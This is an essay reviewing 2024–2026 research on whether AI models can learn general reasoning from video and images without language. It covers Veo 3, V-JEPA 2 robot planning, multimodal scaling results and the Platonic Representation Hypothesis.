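Google's video generator Veo 3 can do an unusually wide range of tasks. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it a first frame and a written instruction, and it generated eight seconds of video. They informally tried 62 tasks, including rolling a burrito and removing objects from a pile in a physically plausible order, and formally measured its performance on seven tasks. Almost none of these tasks resembled what Veo 3 was trained to do.

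In one of the seven, a red circle had to travel through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 succeeded at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Allowing ten attempts raises the score considerably, since a model that solved each maze only one time in seven would also reach about 78%. In another task, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture. It showed the right number within ten attempts up to 93% of the time, while Veo 2 did no better than chance. Veo 3 was less reliable at completing a symmetrical pattern, where rewording the instruction could change the success rate by 40 to 64 percentage points.

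Wiedemer and colleagues compare this step-by-step generation to chain of thought and call it "chain-of-frames". But the service they used also has a language model rewrite each instruction, and they think that model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To check the other results, they gave pictures of the mazes and symmetry puzzles to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve them. So the video generator probably did much of the solving itself.

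Veo 3 still uses language. To follow an instruction to slide the red circle along the white path, it must have learned how those words relate to video. Even excellent performance on mazes therefore can't refute Rothschild's claim.

A defender of video could reply that the words only tell Veo 3 which task to do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether language is the source of general intelligence or only an interface to it. Veo 3's results can't settle that disagreement, because every task came with a written instruction. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same videos, one with captions and one without, and then show both what to do with pictures rather than words.

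### Learning from video alone

Meta's V-JEPA 2 comes much closer to meeting Rothschild's condition. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, without captions. They hid parts of each video and had the model predict a learned summary of the hidden parts instead of their pixels, so it could ignore details such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

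They then froze V-JEPA 2 and trained small classifiers on its activations. On a test of recognising hand movements, one version scored 75.3%, compared with 69.7% for a video model of similar size trained mainly by matching video with text. A higher-resolution version reached 77.3%. On a test of predicting what a cook would do one second later, the right action was among V-JEPA 2's five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over actions. A system built on a large language model scored 27.6%. People provided the labels for the classifiers, but V-JEPA 2 had learned its representations without those labels.

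To control a robot arm, the researchers trained a second network on V-JEPA 2's representations, using less than 62 hours of robot video and a record of the arm's positions. This network predicts the results of many possible movements and selects the one that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video and compared it with Octo, a robot model that combines vision, language and action.

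| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Octo learned by imitating recorded movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 with the last two tasks by giving it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal. They had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. Still, the system learned to plan simple movements in unfamiliar rooms without language.

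Its predecessor, V-JEPA, had already shown some grasp of physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested it on pairs of videos, where one video in each pair broke a physical law, for instance by showing an object vanish. Its prediction errors were significantly larger for the impossible videos. This contradicts Rothschild's statement that no neural network learns intuitive physics just from video, though an opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), argues that visual data may not be enough.

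The V-JEPA 2 results do not refute Rothschild's broader claim, because recognising movements, predicting a cook's next action and moving a cup are separate skills, each with its own added network. None of these tests required the model to reason about numbers or to combine information about physics with information about what a person wanted. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos.

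The results are more of a problem for his explanation that language helps by leaving out irrelevant detail, because V-JEPA 2 learned to leave out detail without words. *PhiZero* (2026) describes a model that goes further by learning discrete symbols for changes in a scene, which it calls a "physical language", from unlabelled video. The model predicts what will happen as a sequence of these symbols, then generates the frames. If a model like this learned to reason generally, Rothschild would be right about compression but wrong that natural language is needed. So far, *PhiZero* reports realistic video and good control over it, which is well short of general reasoning. Other parts of the system may also have learned from language, even though the symbols were learned without labels.

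Vincent Sitzmann, who develops video models at MIT, expects video to matter more than text for robots. He told Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, that language is "the wrong language for embodied intelligence", because movement is continuous and words are not. In *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence*, a thesis Sitzmann co-supervised, Chen (2025) writes that language models with vision often fail at basic spatial tasks such as estimating distances.

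But Sitzmann also describes what he calls the goldfish problem. If a player in a computer game generated by a video model looks away from a mountain and then back, the mountain may have changed shape or vanished. A model with this problem can't yet continue videos in the way that would refute Rothschild. Keeping track of the mountain is easier in text, because a sentence that mentions it stays in a language model's context while the story moves elsewhere.

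### Training on both at once

If text is a lossy compression of reality, as the team from Meta and New York University says, video might supply what is missing and make a model better at language too. Most models that handle both text and images start from a language model that has already been trained, which makes it hard to tell what the images added. For *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models from scratch. The models learned to predict the next token in text and to turn noisy versions of images back into clean ones. The standard version used about 1.5 billion weights for each token.

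Researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus about as many tokens of video, captioned images or a mixture. Adding video made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made it worse. The researchers attribute the worse result to the captions, which differ from ordinary web text, rather than to the images. On a less familiar collection of text, all the models trained with added data did slightly worse than the text-only model.

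The effects on language were small and didn't always go the same way. In a separate comparison that matched total computation, a model trained on text and images had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a model trained on text alone, a difference of about 0.03 bits per token. With a different architecture, the text-only model did better, with a perplexity of 12.0 compared with 12.3 for the model trained on both.

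This is a mild surprise for supporters of the world account who expect images and video to fill the gaps in text. One possibility is that text already contains most of the information about the world that helps to predict text. Another is that video teaches something useful about, say, falling glasses, but that this helps to predict too few tokens to change the average loss. The models may also have been too small to connect what they learned from video with what they read.

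Text helped more in the other direction. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the pictures the models generated, though partly because the tests describe the desired picture in words. When the task was to predict what a moving robot's camera would show next, general video was the most useful addition to the navigation data, but text and captioned images also helped, and each helped more than the same amount of extra navigation data.

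None of this tests Rothschild's claim directly. The standard models received images through SigLIP 2, a component already trained on pictures paired with text, so language had shaped even their video input. Tong and colleagues also tried raw pixels and components trained without language, but those models were still trained on text.

The researchers also measured how much data each kind of material needs. For a given amount of computation C, they found the combination of model size and training data that gave the lowest loss. The best number of training tokens grew roughly as

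text: C^0.53

images: C^0.63.

With 100 times the computation, the best amount of text grows about 11 times and the best amount of image data about 18 times. The best ratio of visual data to text therefore rises with model size. It would be 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion weights as for one with a billion, and 51 times as high for one with a trillion. These last figures are extrapolated far beyond the models that the team trained.

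Rothschild could take this as support, since a model trained on images has to do the sorting that writers have already done. But the figures measure how well a model reconstructs images, including details that no reasoning task requires. The figures also depend on the architecture. When the researchers used a model that sends each token through only a few of its components, the exponents moved closer together, to 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images.

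### Do text and image models converge?

If models learned the same things from text and from images, the choice between them would matter much less to developers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that as neural networks grow and train on more data, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever kind of data it is. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

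Their main evidence came from pictures with captions, 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia. They measured similarity as follows:

1. Run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model.
2. For each picture, list the ten other pictures with the most similar activations.
3. For its caption, list the ten other captions with the most similar activations.
4. Count how many pairs appear in both lists, divide by ten, and average over all the pairs.

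Identical representations would score 1, and random lists of neighbours would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Two models could reach a score of that size by matching only on broad topics. Suppose both sort the 1,024 pairs into the same 14 equal topics, such as birds, buildings and football, but each model's neighbours within a topic are random. Each pair has about 72 others in its topic, so the two models' lists of 10 neighbours would share 10/72 of their entries on average, for a score of 0.14.

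*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested for finer agreement by giving the models many more pairs to choose from. With 1,024 pairs, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135, but with 15 million the score fell to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two disagree even though both matches are good. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the test was still possible to pass.

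Even 0.008 is far above chance. In the example with topics, the models would have to agree on about 12,000 topics to reach that score. But the matches that Koepke and colleagues examined in the larger collections were mostly near-duplicate pictures they had failed to remove. When they lengthened the lists to 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same regardless of the number of pairs. The models seem to agree on broad categories and much less on the details.

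Newer language models and longer captions didn't remove the mismatch between language and vision models. Newer language models did better at science, mathematics and logic without matching the vision model any more closely, though the original trend of better models matching more closely partly continued on tests closer to predicting text. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words. Beyond that length, language and vision models agreed on how to rank all the similarities only 51% to 58% as well as two vision models did. Language models agreed closely with one another about differences within a category, so noise alone doesn't explain their mismatch with vision.

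In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues raised another problem with similarity scores, which tend to be higher for larger models and when researchers compare many layers and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so the highest score will be partly luck. After correcting for these effects, they found little evidence that the overall arrangements converge, but the agreement about neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that this agreement was also coarse, since each item's list of neighbours covered about 1% of the data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that models can increasingly agree on which items are neighbours without agreeing on how far apart they are. There is still no single accepted measure of convergence, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks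 several by how strict they are.

Convergence would favour the world account because a language model and a vision model that trained separately share no data, only whatever caused their data:

world → text → language model

world → photographs → vision model

If a model trained on text and a model trained on images both place cups near glasses and far from dogs, the similarity between real cups and glasses would explain the agreement. If cameras simply recorded whatever was there, how writers reason wouldn't explain why the image model has the same pattern.

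But people choose what to photograph, and they usually choose things they also write about. They point the camera at a dog or a wedding cake, wait for a good moment, and upload the best picture. Wikipedia's editors pick photographs that illustrate the text. Levine contrasts text, which people produce, with video, which cameras produce, but people also decide what to film. Nearly a third of V-JEPA 2's training samples came from tutorials, and the researchers filtered the model's largest source of video to resemble existing collections, mostly of people's actions. The categories that text and image models share may therefore come partly from people's interests. Koepke and colleagues likewise say we should expect broad agreement from overlapping internet data.

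This weakens the inference but doesn't invalidate it. Photographers don't control what dogs look like, and a vision model trained without captions can group dogs together only if they look alike. The broad agreement between vision and language models is therefore some evidence that both have learned about the world. Researchers could test how much of this agreement depends on human selection by training a vision model on footage from cameras placed at random and left running. If that model matched language models as well as other vision models do, people's choice of pictures would not explain the match.
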